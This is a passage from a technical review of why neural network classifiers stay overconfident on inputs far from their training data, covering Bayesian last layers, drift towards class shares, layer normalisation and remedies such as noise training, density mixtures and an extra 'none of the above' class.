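probability ≈ sigmoid(m ÷ √(1 + π × v ÷ 8))

If the variance v is zero, this is the ordinary network's probability. A larger v moves the probability towards 0.5, but the correction never changes the predicted class because the sign of m stays the same.

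In the last linear region, the logit difference is approximately a weighted sum of features that grow in proportion to the distance r. Its mean m and standard deviation therefore also grow in proportion to r, and its variance v grows in proportion to r². For large r, the 1 in the fraction m/√(1 + πv/8) becomes negligible and r cancels, so the fraction tends to a constant. If m = 0.5r and v = 0.04r², that constant is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.627) = 3.99, and confidence tends to 0.98. If v = r² instead, the constant is 0.80, and confidence tends to 0.69.

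Without the approximation, the limit is the probability that the slope is positive, as for a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. This is 0.994 in the first case and still 0.69 in the second. It is also the share p that an ensemble would have if its members were sampled from this distribution over the weights. The Bayesian network does not reach complete certainty because a normal distribution always gives some probability to slopes of the opposite sign.

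So the network is less confident far out, but it need not be much less confident. Four times as much training data would roughly halve the standard deviation of the slope, and the formula's limit in the first case would rise from 0.98 to 0.9997. Kristiadi and colleagues also give an upper bound on the limit for the last-layer version:

confidence far out ≤ sigmoid(|μ| ÷ √(π × λ ÷ 8))

Here |μ| is the length of the mean weight vector, and λ is the variance in the direction the data determine best. With |μ| = 2 and λ = 0.01, the fraction is about 32, so the bound excludes almost nothing.

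The developer can lower the limit by choosing a prior with a larger variance, but this also lowers confidence in the bulk. Validation data lie close to the training data, so choosing the prior by its fit to them doesn't test confidence far away. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose a variance that gave high probabilities to the correct classes of validation images and low confidence on random noise.

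One of their experiments used four pairs of easily confused image classes. For the far inputs, they multiplied the pixel values of 2,000 noise images by 100. Ordinary networks gave these images an average confidence of 98.8% to 100%, and temperature scaling hardly changed that. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, the average was 50.6% to 53.5% for three of the pairs and 67.5% for the fourth, a pair of handwritten digits.

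However, average confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4% for the digits and from 96.3% to 76.4% for the CIFAR-10 pair. Because the predicted classes don't change, a network that was well calibrated before would now be underconfident by about 20 percentage points. The test on far inputs was also favourable, because those inputs were a scaled version of the kind of noise used to choose the prior.

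The theory covers only two classes, but the researchers also tested classifiers with more, using noise multiplied by 2,000. They compared the last-layer version with two versions that cover all layers. The diagonal version ignores correlations between weights, while the Kronecker-factored version keeps some of them. The table shows average confidence on the noise, in percent. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

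| Training data | Ordinary network | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 10 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 1 |

In Kristiadi and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the last-layer Bayesian version was as overconfident as the ordinary network. It gave a real digit higher confidence than a noise image less than 10% of the time, while for the all-layer versions the figure was often above 60%. Their conclusion that all the Bayesian methods do well far from the data is therefore too generous. Speed is a better argument for the last-layer version, which took 1.7 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and at least 100 for the all-layer versions.

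### Better sampling of the weights

*The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that overconfidence far from the data can persist even when accurate Bayesian inference replaces cruder approximations. The experiment used 200 points from each of two compact, well-separated normal classes, centred on (2, 2) and (−2, −2). One of the Bayesian networks tested used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples weights directly from the posterior distribution instead of fitting a simple shape to it. This network and one with dropout had high uncertainty only near the boundary between the classes, whereas a Gaussian process with a radial-basis kernel was uncertain everywhere far from the two clusters.

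The limit for uncertain slopes explains why the uncertainty follows the boundary. Suppose the network's last region is a linear rule with mean weights (1, 1), each with an independent standard deviation of 0.2. Perpendicular to the boundary, the mean slope is 1.41, seven standard deviations above zero, so practically every sampled network predicts the same class. On a ray at 30 degrees to the boundary, 99.98% of sampled networks still do. At 5 degrees, only 73% do. The network is therefore uncertain only within a narrow wedge around the boundary, however far out the input lies.

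Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, and by the ignorance standard it is. But their two classes have the same covariance, so the true log-odds are linear, and near-certainty is correct by the truth standard almost everywhere outside the wedge. The Gaussian process gives the wrong probability there. Their plots show that these networks can't be trusted to flag distant inputs, but not that the networks' probabilities are wrong.

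They repeated the test with handwritten zeros and ones. They took one image of each digit, mixed the two in varying proportions, and then continued along the line joining them beyond both images, by up to the full distance between them. All the methods were uncertain about an even mixture. Beyond the two images, the Gaussian process became uncertain again, while dropout and two kinds of Bayesian network remained confident.

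Dropout detected the digits 2 to 9, which the network had never seen, possibly because the network scores many of them between a typical 0 and a typical 1, where its sub-networks disagree. Detecting unfamiliar classes is therefore weak evidence that dropout would also detect inputs far from the training data in a direction the network associates with one class.

This result also limits Fellaji and colleagues' explanation. A poor approximation to the posterior may well be why larger models report less uncertainty on ordinary test data. But far from the training data, even a better approximation leaves the network certain if the prior and the data together allow almost no slopes of the opposite sign. D'Angelo and Henning's argument about priors suggests the same.

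### Adding infinitely many possible bends

The Laplace limit stays above 0.5 because the mean and standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace this to the finite number of ReLU units. Beyond the last bend in the network's output, the model's uncertainty can include the slope of a straight line, but not the possibility that the line bends again.

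The clinic's data, for example, can't exclude the leftover unit max(0, x − 30) from the earlier example. The extension adds such units at every position c from zero outwards, each with a small random weight that is as likely to be negative as positive. At a reading x, a unit at c has the output x − c and contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)². Only units between 0 and x are on, so the total is

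added variance = σ² × (sum of (x − c)² over all c from 0 to x) = σ² × x³ ÷ 3

where the sum is an integral and σ² sets the scale. The number of active units grows with x, and so does the contribution of each, which is why the variance grows as the cube of the distance. A mirrored set of units covers negative readings. The random weights average zero, so the mean logit stays the same.

When m is proportional to r and v to r³, the fraction in the sigmoid shrinks as 1/√r, so the probability tends to 0.5. The researchers prove that with C classes every probability tends to 1/C if the usual approximations hold. The table compares four cases, all with m = 0.5r.

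| Distance r | v = 0 | v = 0.04r² | v = r² | v = 0.04r² + 0.001r³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | over 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The cubic term has little effect at short distances, which is useful in the bulk, but its effect can also remain small far from the data. In this example, confidence is still 0.89 at a distance of 100. With many features, the added variance is the average of the terms for each feature. If only one of 588 features leaves its normal range, as in the corrupted intensive-care records, the added variance grows 1/588 as fast as it would if all of them moved equally far.

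If developers first centre and scale the inputs, the extension adds almost no variance near the centre of the data, so they can add it to a network that is already trained. Kristiadi and colleagues also applied it to the outputs of the hidden layers to make it react sooner, because an unusual input may lie farther from the training data there than in the original features.

They tested the extension on 1,000 images from each of the same four datasets, multiplied by growing factors. The last-layer Laplace approximation alone never gave all classes equal probability, and its confidence on MNIST stayed far above the ideal 10%. With the extension, confidence fell to the ideal value at fairly small factors, with little change for the original images.

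The researchers also tested unscaled images from other datasets, which lie much closer to the training data. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images and measured the share of foreign images it also accepted, averaged over five datasets. The extension columns differ in whether the researchers used noise images to help set the scale σ².

| Training data | Deep ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | With extension, no noise | With extension, noise |
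|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.0% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| SVHN | 11.3% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

The improvement is large only for MNIST. Even the best version accepted nearly a quarter of the foreign images for CIFAR-10 and almost two thirds for CIFAR-100, so a guaranteed limit at infinite distance provides little information about inputs just outside the data. Setting σ² with noise also made calibration on ordinary images slightly worse, and setting it with real images closer to the training data made calibration worse still. This happens because each layer has only one scale, so a value that gives nearby foreign images a high variance also raises the variance of ordinary images.

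## Whether the effect holds for images and other high-dimensional inputs

Most of the examples so far have had only a few features. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and some of the evidence on inputs like this is against the effect. Kang and colleagues found that as images and texts become less like the training data, a network's output often moves towards the best fixed prediction, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. If networks always did this, they would be less confident about unfamiliar photographs than about familiar ones.

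### Predictions that drift towards the class shares

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. Their test sets included noisy photographs, sketches, clip art, types of animals missing from the training data, skin images from other countries and reviews by other users.

For each test set, they measured how easily a simple second classifier could distinguish it from the training set, on a scale from 0.5 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). They also measured the distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between each prediction and the class shares, averaged over the test set. With ten equally common classes, this distance is 2.30 for a completely certain prediction and 0 for one that gives every class the same probability. The easier a test set was to distinguish, the closer the predictions came to the class shares. The same trend appeared in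 convolutional networks and in a transformer for text.

Some of the networks predicted a number and a standard deviation instead of a class. Their predicted standard deviations grew as the inputs became stranger, as they should if the output is approaching the best fixed prediction. This helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that a classifier might drift towards even odds just because its outputs shrink, since small logits always give nearly equal class probabilities.

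The review data are weaker evidence. The researchers kept only the test reviews the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on ordinary data, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the class shares.

### Why the biases take over

Each layer adds constants called biases to its weighted sums. If the sums are small, the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits further or added more noise to photographs, the sums in the later layers shrank. The weights respond most strongly to combinations of features that are common in training, and the altered images contained less of these combinations. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to each class's share of the training data.

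*DAVIS* (2026), a more recent paper on detecting unfamiliar images, supports the first half of this explanation. It reports that unfamiliar images tend to produce lower and more uniform feature values than images from the training distribution.

Kang and colleagues also proved a result for deep ReLU networks with two classes. Each layer has a single direction such that, if the features have only a small component along it, the final output is small too. The idea that unfamiliar inputs lack this component is a hypothesis based on the measurements, not part of the proof. The proof assumes that no input is longer than 1, so it does not cover inputs that grow without limit.

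They report two cases in which the pattern failed. When they altered digits to fool the network, the features became larger and the predictions moved away from the class shares. The other case was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blur moved its predictions towards the fixed prediction, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away and raised the predicted age. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce strong features if it contains a pattern that the network uses.

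### How deep networks filter unfamiliar images

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) asked why low softmax confidence is a fairly good sign that an image is unfamiliar, when plots with two features show networks that are certain far from the data. In earlier work, softmax confidence detected unfamiliar images with an area under the ROC curve of 75% to 99%, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points.

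One of two proposed reasons why a classifier can detect unfamiliar images is that training spreads the classes evenly in the last layer, which leaves a large uncertain region between them. To test this, the researchers fixed the last layer's weights in several arrangements and trained the rest of the network on images of three handwritten digits. With evenly spread classes, the area under the curve for detecting pictures of clothing was 98.9%, but with three poorer arrangements it was between 69.5% and 73.6%. Accuracy on the digits was always above 99%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

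Second, a deep network detects the features that distinguish its training classes, and unfamiliar images usually contain few of these features or combine them in unusual ways. One experiment demonstrated this with digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels. The network was given about 100 million random patterns, and the ones it classified most confidently looked roughly like digits. These patterns are a tiny sample of the 2^81 possible ones, and the result doesn't show how many unfamiliar images the network would still classify with high confidence.

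Pearce and colleagues argue that plots with only two features give the wrong intuition about photographs, because two features leave a network little to filter. They add that their results do not measure calibration. The area under the curve reflects only ranking.

The filter can also fail completely. One network trained on clothing confused digits with ankle boots because both produced similar features in the last layer. In tests on five image datasets, Pearce and colleagues attributed 7.4 percentage points of the shortfall from perfect detection to such overlap and 4.2 to a group of causes that includes extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out more generally that a detector based on features can only find inputs whose features are unusual.

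### Unfamiliar inputs and magnified inputs

These findings don't contradict the theorem about ReLU networks, because "far" means something different in each. The theorem is about what happens as an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. In the image studies, a far input is unlike the training images but has pixel values in the usual range.

A formula from Pearce and colleagues covers both cases. It assumes K classes whose weight vectors are evenly spread in the last layer:

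confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × e^−[length × (cosine + 1 ÷ (K − 1))])

The length is the length of the feature vector in the last layer. The cosine is 1 if this vector points in the direction of the favoured class, and is lower for unusual combinations of features. The first three rows of the table are based on measurements from a network trained on three digits. The last row is for the third image with its pixels multiplied by 10, ignoring the biases, so the features also grow tenfold.

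| Input | Length | Cosine | Confidence from the formula | Measured confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A digit | 9.0 | 0.65 | over 0.999 | 1.0 |
| A piece of clothing | 2.4 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Another piece of clothing | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| The same piece, pixels × 10 | 15 | 0.25 | over 0.999 | not measured |

An unfamiliar image gets low confidence because its features are weak. Multiplying its pixel values by a large number makes those features strong again, which raises the confidence. In the experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues described earlier, ordinary image networks had an average confidence of about 99% or more on noise images multiplied by 2,000.

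Valid images can't go that far. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and typically lie 0.25 from the middle. No value can be more than 0.5 from the middle, so no valid image can be more than about twice as far from uniform grey as a typical photograph, however many pixels it has. The clinic's reading of 100, by comparison, is ten times its highest training reading. Text is even more restricted, because a text classifier receives words or word parts from a fixed vocabulary, and these can't be scaled up as a numerical reading can.

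The protection therefore comes from the limits on each feature and from the filtering, not from the number of features. The intensive-care records had hundreds of features, and most models still became less uncertain when the value of a single feature grew. Images can also lose the protection through a software error. For example, if a network expects pixel values from 0 to 1 and a program supplies them on the common scale from 0 to 255, every value is 255 times too large.

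### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation keeps the logits from growing without limit. It subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 100, 200 and 300. If the biases before this step are small compared with the signal from the image, later layers receive almost the same values whether the image's pixel values are multiplied by a moderate factor or a large one.

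Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one layer-normalisation layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite bound however far the input is from the training data. Without that layer, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In their experiments with ordinary small networks and one input feature, networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised networks soon levelled off.

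The proof covers networks that predict numerical values and are trained with squared loss. The bound also depends on how training selects among the possible networks. Ziomek and colleagues show that networks with layer normalisation can fit the data perfectly and still have arbitrarily large outputs. Even a finite bound on a classifier's logits would still allow it to give a class a probability close to 1.

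Normalisation also doesn't explain the return to the class shares. Kang and colleagues compared networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and neither, and the features behaved similarly in all three. A normalised network's output levels off at a value that depends on the input's direction, as a tanh network's does, and this value need not be close to the class shares.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two sets of results by distinguishing networks whose outputs continue along their last linear piece from those whose outputs revert to a constant. They say the second kind arises because softmax outputs can't leave the range from 0 to 1, because normalisation limits the features, and because little except the biases contributes to the output for distant inputs in many dimensions. The softmax range doesn't explain why classifiers would revert to a constant, though, because softmax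 doesn't limit the logits.

### What a return to the class shares is worth

Falling back to the class shares is good behaviour by the ignorance standard but can be a large error by the truth standard. Most people can recognise a sketch of a dog, so the true probability of "dog" for a clear sketch is close to 1. If there are 200 equally common classes, a network that has fallen back completely to the class shares gives "dog" a probability of 0.005.

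A network that returns to the class shares can also give a high probability when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose 99% of the scans in a screening programme come from healthy people. If the network returns to the class shares on a corrupted scan, it gives a 0.99 probability that the person is healthy, and a rule that flags low confidence will not flag the scan.

Rocha and colleagues argue that a constant output can be more dangerous than one that grows without limit, because a plausible middling value raises less suspicion. This is convincing for numerical predictions, where an age estimate of 4,000 is obviously wrong but an estimate of 38 is not. It is less convincing for classifiers, because a network that extends its last trend outputs 0.999, which also looks ordinary. Which error is harder to notice depends on the class shares. A 13% risk of death for an unreadable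 intensive-care record looks like a normal result, while a confidence of 0.001 in a task with 1,000 classes stands out.

Low confidence on unusual inputs helps only if it is used to decide whether to answer. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A standard classifier that always picks the most probable class never declines, even if its probabilities have fallen back to each class's share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, guessing earns −3.5 on average. Answering has a positive expected reward only if the probability of being right is above 0.8. A developer could have the classifier decline below that threshold, but this works only if its confidence is accurate on the unusual inputs.

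The average can also hide many confident errors. Suppose a network with ten classes gives equal probabilities to 700 of 1,000 unfamiliar images and a confidence of 0.999 to the other 300. The average confidence is only 0.37, and the average distance from the class shares is 0.69, 70% lower than if all 1,000 images had a confidence of 0.999. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs was less certain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one in about 86% of comparisons, and more certain about the unfamiliar image in the rest.

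### Measurements against labels

Lower confidence on unfamiliar images keeps a classifier calibrated only if confidence falls as much as accuracy. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested this with images whose correct labels are known. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as types of animal, from some subtypes and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. The largest dataset had 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 new ones. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a standard network, trained from scratch. Each cell gives the percentage for familiar subtypes, then for new ones.

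| Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0, 60.7 | 93.4, 82.3 | 2.5, 21.7 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 89.2, 56.8 | 93.4, 84.4 | 4.5, 27.6 |
| Objects, 26 categories | 84.0, 45.3 | 88.1, 71.8 | 4.4, 26.5 |
| iNaturalist species, 25 orders | 76.2, 63.6 | 86.6, 82.9 | 10.3, 19.3 |

Across all the networks and datasets, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 2 to 16. The living things and the objects come from the same benchmark that Kang and colleagues used, and the results of the two studies are consistent. Confidence does move towards the class shares on new subtypes, but not far enough to match accuracy. For the 17 categories of living things, equal shares would mean a confidence of 5.9%. Confidence fell from 93.4% to 84.4%, about a tenth of the way there, while accuracy was 56.8%.

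How far confidence falls also depends on the type of shift. Su and colleagues corrupted familiar images with noise, blur and similar effects until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images, compared with 9.9 on the new subtypes. Tests that use noise and blur, including some by Kang and colleagues, may therefore make the return to the class shares look more reliable than it is for clear pictures of unfamiliar things. Low confidence was also a poor way to detect individual unfamiliar images. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images caught only 12% to 16% of the new subtypes on the first three datasets, and 6% on iNaturalist.

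Pretraining on a large, varied collection of images improves calibration on shifted images. When Su and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the increase in ECE on new subtypes fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points, mainly because confidence dropped further. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as a different mammography scanner or a different staining method for tissue samples. Models that started from large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted images. Pretraining may work partly by making fewer images unfamiliar, in which case it would help less with images unlike anything in the pretraining collection.

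Pearce and colleagues found that detection with a pretrained network had an average area under the curve of 99.5%, compared with 88.4% for networks trained from scratch. But the pretrained network had to distinguish very different collections, such as satellite images and photographs of pets, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of pretraining alone.

Text classifiers also remain overconfident under fairly small changes. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting the input in capital letters reduced one classifier's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error, a version of the ECE, from 0.170 to 0.260. A fine-tuned model's error was only 0.056 on normal text but 0.202 on text in capitals, so its calibration on normal text was a poor guide to its calibration on the altered text.

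*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar failure for a model that finds names in financial documents. On familiar documents, its softmax confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. This fell to 0.63 on news and 0.62 on tweets, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. A generative language model was better calibrated. It took the most frequent of several answers and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. But on both news and tweets, its accuracy dropped in the highest confidence bin, where it should have been highest.

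None of these comparisons with labels includes inputs from the far region. Photographs of new species, scans from another hospital and sentences in capitals are unfamiliar, but their individual features stay within their usual ranges. Magnified noise images lie in the far region but have no correct class, so they can test a network only against the ignorance standard.

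## Methods that limit confidence far from the data

Most remedies for overconfidence try to meet the ignorance standard by giving every class about the same probability when an input is unlike the training data, without changing the probabilities in the bulk. Temperature scaling can't do this, and a Bayesian last layer can do so only with the infinite-feature extension. Other methods train on artificial inputs, change the formula for the probabilities, or leave the classifier unchanged and check its inputs separately.

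### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues add noise images to the training set and penalise the network for being confident about them:

loss = average log loss on training images + λ × average of ln(confidence) on noise images

With ten classes, ln(confidence) is close to 0 when confidence is near 1 and −2.30 when every class has probability 0.1, so the second term is lowest when the probabilities are equal. With λ = 1, noise makes up half of each training batch. The researchers produce the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. They call the training method CEDA, for confidence enhancing data augmentation.

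CEDA penalises confidence only at the noise images it samples, so the network can still assign high confidence to images very close to them. A second version, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), searches around each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and penalises that one. The search can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It takes 40 gradient steps per batch, which makes training much slower.

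The table shows test error and average confidence for networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, in percent.

| | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87 | 8.87 | 8.44 |
| Confidence on CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| On noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| On the worst image near each noise image | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| On house numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
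| On CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

On the three other datasets, neither method raised the test error in the bulk by more than 0.8 percentage points. But neither helped with the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images than noise does.

The theorem about ReLU networks still applies in the far region, because the training changes the weights and not the architecture. Suppose the clinic adds artificial patients with readings from 20 to 50 and trains its network to give each of them a probability of 0.5. After training, the logit difference might still be 0.02 at a reading of 50 and rise by 0.01 per unit beyond that. The probability is then 0.505 at 50, which hardly affects the loss, but 0.9999 at 1,000.

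Hein and colleagues also ran their test with magnified noise images on the ACET networks. The median magnification needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15 for handwritten digits, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When they clipped the magnified images back to the valid pixel range, ordinary networks gave almost all of them a confidence above 95%. ACET networks did so for at most 3.4% of the images on three datasets, but for 50.2% on the house numbers.

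### Outsiders built from training images

Noise is easy to tell apart from photographs, so later methods build artificial inputs closer to the data. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, start with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each training image into a short code and can turn codes back into images. They then divide a space of random vectors into equally probable cells, one for each training image, choosing the division that minimises the average squared distance between a random vector and the code of its cell. This is an optimal transport problem. Where neighbouring cells have codes that point in very different directions, they blend those codes, turn the blends into images and train the classifier to give them equal class probabilities. Many of these images combine features of two classes.

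The researchers compared eight methods with ordinary training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with test error and average confidence in percent.

| Method | Artificial or added inputs | Test error | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Uniform noise | Worst image near noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 5.79 | 86.0 | 84.2 | 87.5 | 98.9 |
| CEDA | noise | 8.55 | 80.2 | 71.6 | 10.0 | 43.0 |
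| ACET | worst images near noise | 6.87 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Density mixture | noise | 5.86 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| CODES | mixtures of classes | 7.73 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 11.1 | 37.7 |
| VOS | unlikely feature values | 5.81 | 81.0 | 73.2 | 80.7 | 95.6 |
| Optimal transport | blends of training images | 7.52 | 64.8 | 13.2 | 10.0 | 26.4 |
| Outlier exposure | other photographs | 6.80 | 80.9 | 55.8 | 26.2 | 91.2 |
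| Density mixture | other photographs | 5.55 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Optimal transport gave the lowest confidence on both sets of foreign images, and the drop for house numbers is very large. However, it also made 173 more errors per 10,000 ordinary test images. Its test error was higher than that of ordinary training on all six datasets in the study, including ImageNet, where it rose from 23.9% to 26.4%. The paper's claim that the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy is therefore wrong. (CEDA also cost 2.8 points here but nothing in Hein and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment, so the cost depends on the training details.)

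The calibration results are doubtful too. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On ImageNet, average confidence with optimal transport was 88.9% and accuracy was 73.6%, so the ECE must be at least 15%, but Tang and colleagues report 2.7%. On CIFAR-100, the gap is 11.6 points, but the reported ECE is 6.9%.

The method does not guarantee low confidence far from the training data, because its artificial images are designed to lie close to that data and the network is still piecewise linear.

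### Mixing with a density model

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, change the formula for the probabilities. They assume that each input comes either from the same source as the training data ("inside") or from somewhere else ("outside"). The probability of a class is then

P(class | x) = P(class | x, inside) × P(inside | x) + P(class | x, outside) × P(outside | x)

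The network supplies P(class | x, inside). For outside inputs, each of the K classes gets 1/K. Bayes' formula gives P(inside | x) from two densities and the prior odds λ that an input comes from outside. Putting these together,

P(class | x) = [network's probability × density(x | inside) + λ × density(x | outside) ÷ K] ÷ [density(x | inside) + λ × density(x | outside)]

Suppose there are two classes, λ is 1, the network gives one class a probability of 0.99, and the input is 100 times as likely under the outside density as under the inside density. The output for that class is (0.99 × 1 + 0.5 × 100) ÷ 101 = 0.505. If the input is instead 100 times as likely under the inside density, the output is 0.985. The formula never changes which class is most probable.

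Each density is a mixture of 100 normal distributions. The guarantee holds only if every normal distribution in the outside mixture is wider than every one in the inside mixture. As with the two normal classes earlier, the wider density then dominates far from the data, so the output tends to 1/K in every direction. Meinke and Hein also derive a distance beyond which the output is at most a chosen margin above 1/K.

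λ determines how much the method worsens predictions in the bulk. For the clinic, let the inside density be normal with a standard deviation of 5 and the outside density normal with a standard deviation of 10, both centred on 0.

| Reading | Clinic's rule | Mixture, λ = 1 | Mixture, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

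With λ = 1, the mixture lowers a correct probability at a reading of 10 from 0.67 to 0.55. With λ = 0.01, it leaves probabilities in the bulk almost unchanged and still reaches 0.5 by a reading of 30. The choice of λ matters less for images, because small differences between the densities multiply over thousands of pixels. If each of 3,072 independent pixel values is 1% more likely under the inside density, the whole image is about 19 trillion times more likely. With ratios this extreme, the formula either leaves the classifier's probability nearly unchanged or replaces it almost entirely.

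Meinke and Hein used λ = 1 and trained the network and the densities together, with a large collection of photographs as outside inputs. Test error was 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's on four datasets, and it rose from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that the method loses no accuracy, which is fair for the first four datasets.

Because the densities are simple, the researchers can also bound the confidence throughout a neighbourhood of an input. Around each of 200 noise images, they found the largest neighbourhood in which their classifier's confidence provably stays within 10% of an equal share among the classes (below 11% with ten classes). They then searched these neighbourhoods for images on which other methods were more confident than on a typical real test image. Across all five datasets, the search succeeded every time for ordinary networks,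 deep ensembles and outlier exposure, but at most 3.5% of the time for ACET. The comparison favours the researchers' classifier, because its own bound determined where to search, but it shows that low confidence on random noise doesn't guarantee low confidence on nearby images.

The densities contribute less near the data, where most of the improvement seems to come from the extra photographs. Outlier exposure trains an ordinary network to give every class equal probability on the same photographs, without a density model. It distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an area under the ROC curve of 95.3%, compared with 94.2% for the mixture and 87.3% for an ordinary network without this training.

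### An added class that grows faster

Rashid and colleagues add a class that stands for "none of the above". An ordinary extra class doesn't solve the problem, because its logit also grows in a straight line and another class can overtake it. They therefore compute its logit from the squares of the last layer's features:

logit(extra class) = sum of (positive weight × feature²) + constant

If the features grow in proportion to distance, this logit grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds all the others. The researchers prove that, for any architecture, no original class can reach a probability of 1 in the limit. For ReLU networks, they also prove under a mild condition that the extra class becomes the most probable in almost every direction.

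Suppose the clinic adds an extra class with the logit 0.001 × x² − 5 to its original rule.

| Reading x | Ill | Healthy | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.18 | under 0.001 | 0.82 |
| 200 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

The method hardly changes the probabilities at 10, but it also fails to help at 50, where there are no data. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the distance at which the extra class takes over depends on the fitted weights. The extra class detects strange inputs but doesn't correct the odds between ill and healthy. At a reading of 100 they are still 1,024 to one, so the probability of illness, given that the patient is either ill or healthy, is still 0.999.

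Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 random photographs and then tested the method on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 10,000. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the standard network accepted over 99% of this noise on all five datasets, while the method accepted none. The method also accepted fewer out-of-distribution images of normal brightness, accepting 6.0% for CIFAR-10 and 25.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 51.1% and 77.2% for the standard network.

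An ordinary extra class without the squares did as well on the foreign images (5.7% and 27.5%) but was unreliable on the magnified noise. So the squares help far from the data, and training on extra photographs helps near it.

### Replacing each linear piece by a local density

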